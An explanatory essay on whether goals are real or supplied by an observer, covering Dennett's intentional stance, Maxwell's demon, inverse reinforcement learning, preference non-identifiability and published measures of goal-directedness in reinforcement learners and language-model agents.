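Only something with beliefs and aims can make predictions. If the anteater had a goal only because a zoologist interpreted it, we would have to ask what gave the zoologist her beliefs. A second zoologist could interpret the first, but then we would need a third. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, points out that any theory that ties belief to the judgements of an ideal interpreter already assumes that interpreters have beliefs. He takes this as a reason to deny that such a theory could explain what it is to have a belief.

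On the 1981 version of Dennett's view, the regress does not start, because the zoologist's behaviour only has to be predictable from the intentional stance, and it can be predictable without anyone predicting it. Dennett says that where there are intelligent beings, the patterns must be there "whether or not we care to see them". He adds that beings who observe and communicate have to take the stance towards themselves, so even his Martians would have the idea of a belief.

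The method is also circular in a smaller way, because a zoologist needs to know what the anteater wants to work out what it believes, and what it believes to work out what it wants. Dennett admits this, and in 1971 he based both attributions on regularities of behaviour, on what a creature needs to survive, and on the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. *Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad* (2016) argues that this appeal to evolution does not solve the problem. It would certainly help less with a new machine than with an anteater.

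A third objection from Byrne is that an interpreter can't discover every belief. A man walking in the woods sees a rabbit, thinks "a rabbit", gives no sign of it and forgets it a minute later. He believed there was a rabbit, but nobody watching him could have known. The obvious reply is to include what he *would* have done, such as mentioning the rabbit if he had met a hunter. Byrne answers that an interpreter who knew all such facts would no longer resemble an ordinary person who watches what others do. This is a problem for any view on which a good enough observer settles what someone believes. It is less of a problem for the view that the pattern is in how the man would behave, but that view gives the observer only a small role.

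### A counter or a belief

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) models part of Dennett's idea mathematically. In the model, the theorist knows what the system would do in every case. At each step, the system receives an input from a set S and produces an action from a set A. Its *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action after any history of inputs and actions.

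We can describe the same policy in two ways. One is by a mechanism, with internal states and rules for how they change. The other is by an imagined environment, ε, which receives the system's actions and returns inputs, and which also produces a signal of success or failure that the system cannot see. The environment represents what the system supposedly believes about the world, and the success signal represents its goal. The real world may be quite different. The description fits if no other policy ρ would do better in that environment:

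P(at least one success | π, ε) ≥ P(at least one success | ρ, ε).

A toy anteater that always claws three times and then licks can be described by its mechanism, as having a counter that switches from clawing to licking after three strokes, or by goal and belief, as wanting ants and thinking that they are behind three layers of earth. These descriptions are compatible. But we could also say that the toy wants to wet the inside of the mound. Several attributions can fit because the condition requires only that the policy be the best possible in an imagined environment, and one policy can be the best in many.

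McGregor and colleagues also ask whether an attribution stays consistent over time. They prove that if a belief fits the system now, an updated version of it will always fit after the next action and input, provided that the system's memory and other abilities are unlimited. The update follows Bayes' rule, but oddly, we must also treat the system as assuming that it has not succeeded yet, even if it has.

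An example of theirs, moved to the grassland, shows why. A toy anteater with no sense of taste wants to eat ants at least once. It licks a mound. There is a 0.9 chance that it gets ants, in which case any others are to the left, and a 0.1 chance that it gets none, in which case the ants are to the right. It cannot tell which has happened. Its chances of having eaten at least once are then

left: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

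right: 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.

The toy anteater should go right, although the ants are probably on the left. We can say that it assumes it has not eaten and is therefore sure that the ants are on the right, or that it thinks they are probably on the left but has no interest in a second meal. McGregor and colleagues show that a description of the second kind, which uses the ordinary form of Bayes' rule, is always available as well. Jones and Brown made different predictions about some mounds, whereas these two descriptions agree about everything the toy anteater would ever do.

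A system with limited memory may have the best policy that its memory allows, yet no attributed belief that updates consistently will fit it.

Whether a policy is the best one for a given environment can be proved, so the observer can choose only among the descriptions that fit. But the model has no equivalent of Dennett's test of usefulness, and under it even the lectern would have a goal. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not yet show which attributions are better than others.

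### Goals that observers make

The physicist Inés Samengo gives the observer a larger role in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017). Samengo notes that a system with a goal reaches much the same end state from many starting states. A football, for example, could start anywhere in the stadium but ends up in the net. This convergence reduces the system's entropy, which here measures how many states it could be in. But, as with the ball in the bowl, the information about the starting state has only moved elsewhere, so whether entropy falls depends on what the observer leaves out.

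Samengo's main example is the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's imaginary demon, which guards a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, until they are all on the left. If there are 100 molecules and we count only which side each is on, the number of possible arrangements falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to one, so the gas loses 100 bits of entropy. An observer who looks only at the gas can say that it "wants" to shrink. But the demon had to record where each molecule was, so its memory has gained those 100 bits. If the observer counts the demon as part of the system, entropy has not fallen and there is no goal.

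Samengo concludes that agents with purposes "do not exist per se" and that observers construct them by deciding where a system ends. A plant seems to aim at growing because people count what comes up every spring as part of the plant, but not the dirt left on the ground every autumn.

Dennett would accept much of this. Samengo also thinks that people attribute purposes because it is an easy way to predict, and that some attributions predict badly. For example, if the demon worked only on weekdays, "the gas wants to shrink" would be wrong on weekends. But Dennett thinks the observer picks out one of the patterns that were already there, whereas Samengo thinks there is no goal until somebody has drawn the boundary.

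The demon does not establish the stronger conclusion. The entropy of the gas without the demon falls by 100 bits whether or not anyone has ever considered that system separately, much as the sleeping passenger has a speed relative to the track. The example supports the frame claim, that goals are relative to a choice of system and variables, but nobody needs to have actually made that choice. It also shows that falling entropy is too weak a test for a goal, since few people would say that the gas has a problem when the door jams.

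The regress is harder for Samengo to escape than for Dennett. She says that observing a goal is itself goal-directed behaviour, so observers are themselves agents that observers create. Dennett can answer that a zoologist's aims are a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it, but someone who thinks that noticing an aim creates it cannot give this answer. Samengo recognises the difficulty. She suggests that a brain creates a self in the same way it attributes purposes to other things, but does not claim to know how the self and its observer are related. If an anteater's brain does this too, the animal at the wall could have a goal with no zoologist there, because its own mind would have drawn the boundary.

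## If any behaviour fits some goal, is attributing one arbitrary?

Every behaviour is the best possible way of reaching some goal, and the proof takes only three steps.

1. Write down everything a system does and everything that happens to it, in order. Call this its history, h*.
2. Define a utility function U, which gives each possible history a number, with higher numbers for better ones. Let U(h*) = 1, and let U(h) = 0 for every other history h.
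3. No behaviour can score more than 1, and the system's own behaviour scores 1. So its behaviour is optimal for U.

If chance plays a part, the same behaviour can lead to several histories. U can then assign 1 to every history in which the system always acts as it is disposed to act, and 0 to the rest, so the behaviour still scores 1 whichever history occurs.

The proof applies to the anteater, the river and a lectern that never moves. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. This matters for coherence arguments, which hold that an agent does best if it assigns consistent numerical values to whatever it cares about (a utility function) and maximises the expected total. If twitching also maximises something, an agent can meet this standard without pursuing anything people would recognise as a goal. AI Impacts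 accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour.

Someone who thinks that observers supply goals can also use the proof to support that view. If countless goals fit what the anteater does, the zoologist who says its goal is "eating ants" seems to have chosen that goal arbitrarily.

### A, B, A, B

In 2008, in the comments under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko said that some agents do not maximise a utility function. Another reader asked for an example. Roko offered a program in a toy universe with only two states, A and B. The program outputs A, then B, and repeats. The AI researcher Shane Legg asked why it couldn't have a utility function that gives 1 to alternating between A and B, and 0 to everything else.

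Roko answered that the claim was about utility functions that value single states of the universe. If utility functions can value whole histories, every agent is trivially a utility maximiser. If they value only single states, there are only three possibilities.

- If U(A) is greater than U(B), the program would do better to stay in A.
- If U(B) is greater than U(A), it would do better to stay in B.
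- If they are equal, alternating is optimal, but so is every other sequence.

So no way of valuing the two states gives the program a reason to alternate.

Banning utility functions over histories in response would exclude some ordinary goals. Another commenter, Carl, pointed out that standard theories use such functions, and that someone who values pleasure can't be valuing the state of the world at a single instant, because pleasure takes time. A climber who wants to reach a summit on foot also cares how she gets there, so a helicopter ride would not satisfy her.

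The ban would also be easy to get round. If a state records the previous output as well as the present one, "B, just after A" is a single state, and a utility function over states can assign it a value. Whether the program maximises such a function therefore depends on what we decide to include in a state.

A third commenter proposed a more forgiving function than Legg's. It divides the sequence of states into pairs and gives each pair 2 points if it is B then A, 1 point if only one of the two is right, and 0 if neither is. If the universe starts in B, the program gets full marks. Suppose a fault makes the program run its first line twice. From then on, every pair is A then B and scores 0. The program could correct this by repeating an output once more, but it never does, which is a good reason to doubt that its goal was to earn those points.

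Legg's utility function still fits the program's behaviour after the fault. After one mistake, every possible continuation is worth 0, so whatever the program does next is optimal. No test could count against a utility function made to fit the behaviour in this way. But like a ranking invented after the event, it doesn't help predict what the system will do next.

### What a watcher can infer

DQN used reinforcement learning, which means it learned how to behave from rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They find that a key difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same policy.

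Suppose an anteater can walk with equal ease to an ant mound, a termite mound or a patch of bare ground, and always goes to the ants. This is optimal as long as neither of the other places has a higher reward. The rewards for ants, termites and bare ground could therefore be (10, 9, 0), (10, 0, 9) or (0, 0, 0). With the first set, the anteater likes termites nearly as much as ants. With the second, it likes bare ground nearly as much as ants, and with the third, it doesn't care where it goes.

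Ng and Russell suggest choosing the rewards that make the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. If rewards run from 0 to 10, this gives (10, 0, 0). It's a sensible guess, but it gives termites and bare ground the same reward, and nothing the anteater has done shows that it is indifferent between them.

An experimenter could find out by fencing off the ant mound. If the anteater then goes to the termites, (10, 0, 9) is wrong. Behaviour is more informative when an agent chooses better actions more often, rather than choosing the best one every time. If an anteater went to the termites on one visit in ten, that would show how much it preferred ants. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if such an agent has the same rewards in sufficiently different environments, its behaviour there determines those rewards up to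 a constant, which makes no difference to what it prefers.

Researchers usually see only some of what an agent does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they then treat the reward as a weighted sum of features of the situation:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ measures one feature of the state s, such as how many ants the animal is eating, and each α is the weight that the researchers try to find. If they include ants eaten and distance walked but leave out damage to the mound, they will never conclude that the animal likes breaking mounds. They can correct this choice by adding the feature later if their predictions turn out badly.

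### An anteater that hates ants

All of these methods assume that the system is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy π:

p(R) = π.

The planner p contains all the agent's intelligence, along with its biases and mistakes. Someone who knows only the policy π has to work out both p and the reward function R. This is impossible without further assumptions, because any reward function fits any policy if the planner is odd enough, such as one that produces π whatever the rewards are.

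A toy anteater claws when it faces a wall and licks when it faces an opening. At least five descriptions fit this behaviour perfectly.

| Description | What the toy values | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1 for eating ants | Plans to get as much reward as possible |
| Reversed | −1 for eating ants | Plans to get as little reward as possible |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Claws at walls and licks at openings regardless |
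| Greedy | +1 for clawing at a wall or licking at an opening | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for clawing at a wall or licking at an opening | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All five descriptions predict the same behaviour, but they differ on whether the toy has a problem. On the ordinary description, the wall keeps the toy from what it wants. On the reversed one, the toy hates ants and has terrible judgement, and only the wall protects it. On the indifferent one, the wall makes no difference to it. Any of the five is enough to predict what the toy will do, but helping it requires knowing whether to break the wall. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes the same distinction, between attributing preferences to people in order to predict their behaviour and doing so in order to satisfy those preferences.

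Simplicity may not favour the description most people would accept, even if the reversed description seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour takes 1,000 bits. The indifferent description needs only a few more, say 10, to add that the person values nothing. A description that most people would accept has to specify what the person wants and which of their choices are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include details like that and classify them as errors. If it took 1,200 bits, a preference for simplicity would favour the claim that the person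 values nothing.

Simplicity does even less to rule out the reversed description. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward turns the ordinary description into the reversed one, so the two are about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how rational they are, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. They suggest that people share such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes.

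But the figure of 1,200 bits could be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the indifferent description is close to the simplest possible, but they only conjecture, with informal arguments, that the ordinary description is much more complex. For an animal with flexible behaviour, the shortest program for its policy might be one that computes how to get ants. The indifferent description would then contain that program plus a statement that the animal values nothing, and anyone who read the program would find the goal in it.

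The argument may also prove too much, since a similar one applies to physics. Physicists explain what happens in the universe by its starting conditions and its laws. One could say instead that the universe started empty and has a single law, that everything happens exactly as it did. We can build this description from the simplest program for the universe's history while adding hardly anything to its length. Yet few people conclude that simplicity can't help physicists tell laws from starting conditions.

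The reversed description is harder to dismiss. If the two minus signs take 5 bits, the usual way of turning simplicity into probability makes the ordinary description 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. But this ratio depends on the programming language, and the reversed planner might be shorter in a language whose basic operation is to find the lowest number instead of the highest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a strange enough language could make any description the simplest, and that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

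Looking inside the toy might not help either. Suppose it contains a signal that gets stronger when a plan leads to ants, and it carries out the plan with the strongest signal. We could label the signal "good" or "bad", just as we could label Block's device "and" or "or". To choose a label, we need some other fact. For Searle, it would be how hunger and eating feel to the animal, whereas the toy presumably feels nothing. For Mossio and colleagues, it would be that eating helps keep the animal alive.

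The theorem is therefore a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that having a goal is only behaving in a certain way. It is less of a difficulty for people who think that goals depend on feelings or on how a body maintains itself. The theorem is about what someone can infer from a policy, and people usually know what they want without inferring it from their own policy.

### Four conditions and four choices

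In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a more general conclusion about agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They start from four conditions for agency, taken largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that for each one, somebody has to make a choice before deciding whether a system meets it.

1. **Individuality.** The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or not, depending on what the person is doing. A learning program has several possible boundaries too, since we could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
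2. **Source of action.** The system moves itself and is not just pushed around. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. To test for this, researchers draw up a model of causes and effects, and the answer can depend on which variables they put in it.
3. **Normativity.** The system has a goal that guides how it deals with its surroundings. Someone has to say which goals are meaningful, because every system with outputs fits some goal.
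4. **Adaptivity.** What the system does depends on what happens to it. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if we count any change in its output. If we ask whether its rule ever changes, it isn't.

Abel and colleagues call the four choices "arbitrary" and refer to them together as a reference frame. The third choice matters most here. They point out that a rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of setting the room to 20 °C. A reward function that gives 0 to everything fits any system. We can exclude such goals by preferring simple explanations, or by asking, as Dennett does, whether talk of goals is useful. But Abel and colleagues count any such principle as part of the frame, and they leave open which principles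 for choosing a frame are defensible.

Some of these choices are about what words mean. To count the tall people in a room, we first have to choose a minimum height. A minimum of 180 centimetres may give a different number from a minimum of 190, but the choice doesn't change anyone's height. The choice about adaptivity seems similar. Two researchers could agree about everything a program does and still disagree about whether to call it adaptive, and they could end the disagreement by using two different words.

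The argument is also stronger for some cases than for others. For source of action, Abel and colleagues claim only that two plausible choices of variables give different answers in some cases. That may be true of the thermostat. To show the same for the anteater, they would need a plausible frame in which a hungry animal clawing at a mound is not after food. A frame that attributed goals to the rock would not be enough, because everyone agrees that some frames are silly.

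A larger problem with the argument is that attributing a goal may depend on a frame without being arbitrary. The choice of goal probably is arbitrary in the sense that logic doesn't force it, but so is the choice of a kilometre as a unit of length. The argument needs another step to show that the choice is arbitrary in the sense that the facts support no goal better than any other.

### Does anything convert one goal into another?

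Velocity needs a frame of reference, and nobody concludes that speeds are made up. This is partly because there is a rule for converting between frames. If a passenger's velocity is v in one frame, and a second frame moves at velocity u relative to the first, her velocity in the second frame is

v′ = v − u.

A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train going at 100 moves at 105 relative to the track. Relative to her seat, she moves at 105 − 100 = 5, and relative to a car driving alongside at 80, she moves at 105 − 80 = 25. Anyone with one of these figures and the speed of the other frame can calculate the rest. Other facts are the same in every frame, such as whether she bumps into the ticket inspector. (At speeds close to that of light, the rule is more complicated, but there is still a rule.)

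Some descriptions of goals also come with a rule for converting them into other descriptions. *probability is real and value is complex* describes how we can change an agent's beliefs and values together so that its preferences stay the same. In a simpler example than the post's, an anteater chooses between two mounds. The left mound has a half chance of holding a colony worth 4 and otherwise holds nothing, while the right mound is certain to be worth 1. On average, the left mound is worth ½ × 4 = 2, so the anteater goes left.

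Suppose we now multiply the probability of each possible event by 1 + V, where V is its value, divide its value by the same amount, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rich colony is now worth 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, the empty mound is still worth 0, and the mound on the right is worth 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. If the anteater goes left, a rich colony was as likely as an empty mound but is now five times as likely, so its probability is 5/6. The left mound is worth 5/6 × 0.8, or about 0.67, on average. This is more than 0.5, so the anteater still goes left.

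Two zoologists could describe the same anteater's behaviour differently. One might say that it loves rich colonies but is unsure of finding one, and the other that it likes them less but is more confident of finding one. We can convert either description into the other, so the zoologists' disagreement would be much like one between someone on a train and someone beside the track about how fast a passenger is moving.

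But under the new description, the anteater oddly treats its own decision to go left as evidence that the left mound is rich. If it goes right, the chance that the left mound is rich is still a half, because both possibilities have the same value and their probabilities grow equally. We could rule such descriptions out by requiring that whether a mound is rich doesn't depend on which way the anteater turns. The example in *probability is real and value is complex* has a similar oddity, and some commenters doubted that the conversion was more than a mathematical trick.

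The rule also connects only descriptions with the same preferences, so it can't turn an anteater that wants ants into one that hates them. Inserting the two minus signs does that, and inserting them again reverses the change. But nobody can convert the indifferent description back into the ordinary one, because it leaves out the reward. If we know only that the toy claws at walls and values nothing, we can't recover what it valued in the original description.

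If we allow all five descriptions of the toy, they share only its behaviour. Goals would then have a much weaker claim than velocities to exist independently of an observer, and people who say that an observer supplies the goal would have a strong case. Anyone who thinks the anteater has a goal needs a reason to think some frames are better than others.

Even in physics, frames are not all equally good. If someone on a spinning roundabout puts down a ball, it rolls outwards. To explain this in a frame that spins with the roundabout, we have to add an outward force that nothing is exerting. In a frame that doesn't spin, we don't need the extra force, and nobody chose which frames need it.

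### Narrowing the choice

Testing predictions in new situations rules out many goals, as the broken mound ruled out "making a hole in the wall". A zoologist can always change a goal that fails this test to fit what the animal did. If the anteater claws five times at a mound with five layers of wall, the zoologist can change "clawing three times and then licking" to "three times here and five times there", but she will have to change it again at the next mound.

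Prediction stops helping the zoologist choose between goals once she knows what the anteater would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume this complete knowledge from the start, so predictions can't distinguish their descriptions. A real zoologist never knows that much. Most rival goals she could think of would lead to different predictions in some situation, but the reversed description would always lead to the same ones.

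Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a difficulty like Winning's about how broadly to describe a goal. They ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it for later, and whether legal rights to the cheese would satisfy it. If a list of conditions describes one goal, adding another condition describes a different one. They doubt there is a general way to tell which of the two a system is directed towards.

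Many of these cases have an answer. We can swap the cheese for another piece and see whether the mouse goes for it. We can be fairly sure that the mouse does not want legal rights, since nothing it does responds to them. If two descriptions of its goal fit equally well in every situation the mouse could ever meet, and nothing inside the mouse favours either one, its goal may not be that specific. Similarly, a man who wants a cup of tea may have no preference about the colour of the cup. He still wants tea, whether we describe his goal as "tea in a blue or a green cup" or as "tea in any cup".

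The boundaries of the thing that has the goal might also narrow the choice. *A Matter of Time* (2026) holds that an outside observer usually specifies a machine's goal in advance, whereas an autonomous organisation, such as a living thing, generates its own most basic goal, which is to become and remain a viable unity. If so, an observer doesn't need to decide where the anteater ends, because the animal's body maintains its claws and tongue but not the mound.

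Viability could also help with the minus signs. Eating ants keeps the anteater going, so by this standard ants are good for it, and the reversed description has the wrong sign. The standard works less well for the rat that eats poisoned bait, unless we consider what sweet food usually does for rats. We also can't use it to determine whether the anteater prefers ants to termites, since either would keep it alive. We would have to go back to watching what the anteater does.

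Where the boundary between an agent and its surroundings is unclear, moving it may not change the goal. When Sultan joined two sticks to reach the banana, we could have counted the sticks as part of his arm or as tools he was holding. That choice affects whether we say the banana was within his reach, but he was trying to get it either way.

Where we draw the boundary matters more for the software agent. Suppose the company that sells the agent adds a separate program that checks every action and blocks any attempt to write to a folder without permission. If we draw the boundary around the language model alone, the check is an obstacle between the agent and its goal of filing the report. If we include the check, the agent has a rule against writing to that folder, and nothing outside the agent blocked the attempt. The company could remove the check without changing the model, which is a reason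 to draw the boundary around the model. But the company could also retrain the model, and the agent, unlike the anteater, does nothing to maintain either part.

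## Can the goal-directedness of an AI system be measured objectively?

People who deploy software agents want to know which goals an agent will pursue and how hard, even if nobody has settled where the agent ends and its environment begins. Since 2018, AI researchers have proposed several ways to calculate this. Each requires someone to choose inputs first, such as a list of possible goals or a set of variables. A good way to judge a measure is to see how much its result changes when those inputs change.

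### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast between stances into a calculation. It starts from a record of what a system sensed and did, and compares two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a table of reactions, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best step towards it, with some rate of mistakes. Let M_d be the probability of the record averaged over many devices, and M_g its probability averaged over many agents. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

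P(agent | record) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d).

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Its moves can be explained as those of a device, which reacts to its last move and to whatever is in front of it, or as those of an agent, which is trying to reach one of the balloons. The table shows each explanation's score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the explanation gives to the record of moves. A lower score is better, and each point lower means the record is about 2.7 times as probable under that explanation.

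| What the triangle does | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight route, the agent explanation is better by about 6.85 points. It makes the record e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable, which gives a 99.9 per cent probability that the triangle is an agent. For the random walk, that probability is 8 per cent.

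In another trial, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. The device explanation scores 64.5, where lower is better. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the agent explanation scores 92.1, so the triangle counts as a device. If agents may change their goals, the agent explanation of the same movements scores 30.3, so the triangle is almost certainly an agent.

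Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the question observer-relative, because the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can use each explanation. A longer record need not remove the dependence. If "devices" include every possible program, some of them contain a planner that works out the best route to a goal. An agent explanation can then beat the best device explanation by no more than roughly the length of the planner, however long the record. Two observers could make the same predictions, using programs that both contain the goal, and disagree only about whether to call a program with a planner a "device".

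### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is not an agent under this definition, because it would keep its shape if the pipe were wider. A method that considers only what a system actually does might classify the rock as an agent, because its shape is the best possible one for stopping the water.

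Their method needs a list of variables and the results of experiments that change how those variables affect one another. Its output is a diagram that labels some variables as decisions and others as the things those decisions are for. In their simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

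0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. Now suppose the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this. If it starts going left, it passes the test. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips.

Further experiments can separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice. That suggests it cares about its position only as a way to get cheese.

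A thermostat fails the test because it would still turn the heater on in a cold room if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so the thermostat and its designers pass when taken together. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about programs trained by reinforcement learning. The finished program usually doesn't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different program if the program's actions had had different effects. The software agent with the unfiled report may be an exception, since it might change its plan without retraining if its instructions warned that the shared folder now deletes everything put in it.

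This is a better test than fitting a goal to a single record, and it resembles what Gordon did with birdseed. It still depends on where we draw the boundary, as the thermostat shows. The proof that the method labels every variable correctly also assumes that agents always respond in the best way to a change they know about, which few animals do.

### A small grid, worked through

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's behaviour. The measure needs the system's policy, a utility function, and an environment in which researchers can try out other policies. In a grassland version of the paper's example, a toy anteater stands on the middle of three squares. The ants are on the left or right square with equal probability, the toy can detect which, and it moves one square. Reaching the ants is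 worth 1 and missing them −1. Suppose the toy moves towards the ants 80 per cent of the time.

1. Predict its moves without any goal. Each of the two moves has a probability of ½, and the natural logarithm of ½ is −0.69.
2. Predict its moves from the goal, allowing for mistakes. The model gives a move towards the ants a probability of e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β). At β = 0, this is a coin toss, and as β grows it approaches certainty.
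3. Find the β that predicts best. Here it is ln 2, because 2 ÷ (2 + ½) = 0.8.
4. Work out the average logarithm of the probability that this model gave to what the toy did: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
5. Subtract the first result from the second: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

| How often the toy moves towards the ants | Score for the goal of reaching ants |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 |
| 80 per cent | 0.19 |
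| 95 per cent | 0.49 |
| Always | 0.69 |
| Never | 0.69 |

In the last row, a toy that always avoids the ants gets full marks for the goal of reaching them, because the measure shows only how unlikely it is that the toy's success or failure is an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance. That would show whether the toy tends to reach the ants, but a toy that reaches them could still have the goal of avoiding them and choose badly.

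The measure does better with other rival goals. Suppose the ants are on the right half the time and the toy always reaches them. The goal "being on the right" then predicts the toy's moves no better than chance, so it scores 0. If the ants had always been on the right, both goals would have scored 0.69. An experimenter can therefore tell the two goals apart by moving the ants around, but not by leaving them on the right.

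Scores are hard to compare between tasks because a longer task gives a system more chances to show that it is aiming at something. A task with ten choices like this one would have a maximum score of 6.9 instead of 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff, a target and a wind that sometimes blows the agent off course. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards 0. They then enlarged the target from one square to four and computed the best policy for each size. The score for reaching the target fell, because hitting an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming. But when they let a program search for the utility function that scored highest, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, and the goal of reaching only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the goal they had used to compute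 its policy.

The choice of variables matters even more. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding the system's own actions from the variables used to define a goal. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

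Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something easier to compute. They generate some policies at random and others by choosing a random reward function and solving for a nearly optimal policy. They then train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. If it thinks a new policy has a probability p of being the second kind, the policy's goal-directedness is

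G = p ÷ (1 − p),

so a policy with p = 0.8 scores 4. In small artificial environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed where it was, which the classifier took as a sign of having no goal. An anteater that had found a rich mound and stayed there might therefore get a low score.

Xu and Rivera also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. In one version, every word or part of a word counted towards the training signal, and in another only one, chosen at random, did. A classifier could usually identify the version from its activations (the numbers inside a network while it runs), even for models trained on a different set of maths problems. So training changes a model's activations in a recognisable way, but that change may have little to do with whether the model has a goal.

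### Language models with blocks

A system may fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

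In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is unreliable. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, and the model's towers average 16.5 but would average 17 if it measured as well as it can. Then GD = (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75. To estimate the figure of 17, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to measure blocks, recorded its errors, and simulated towers built with errors of that size.

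They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs for each setting. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough for it to make full use of its abilities.

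The eight models came out in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a separate test, where a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task, although all the tasks involved blocks. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

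A low score also has more than one explanation. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once might be pursuing that goal very effectively, but the score measures only how far it pursues the goal in its instructions.

In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested persistence more directly by asking agents to collect a certain number of different items from a set of files. A separate program checked how many were valid. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 completed many of the 50-item tasks, but with 100 items, each succeeded in only three of nine attempts per condition. In other comparisons, adding a controller that tracked how much work remained improved the results. The controller for one type of task raised success to between 25 and 50 per cent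 in settings where the standard controllers had completed nothing. So whether an agent persists can depend on the program around the language model as well as on the model.

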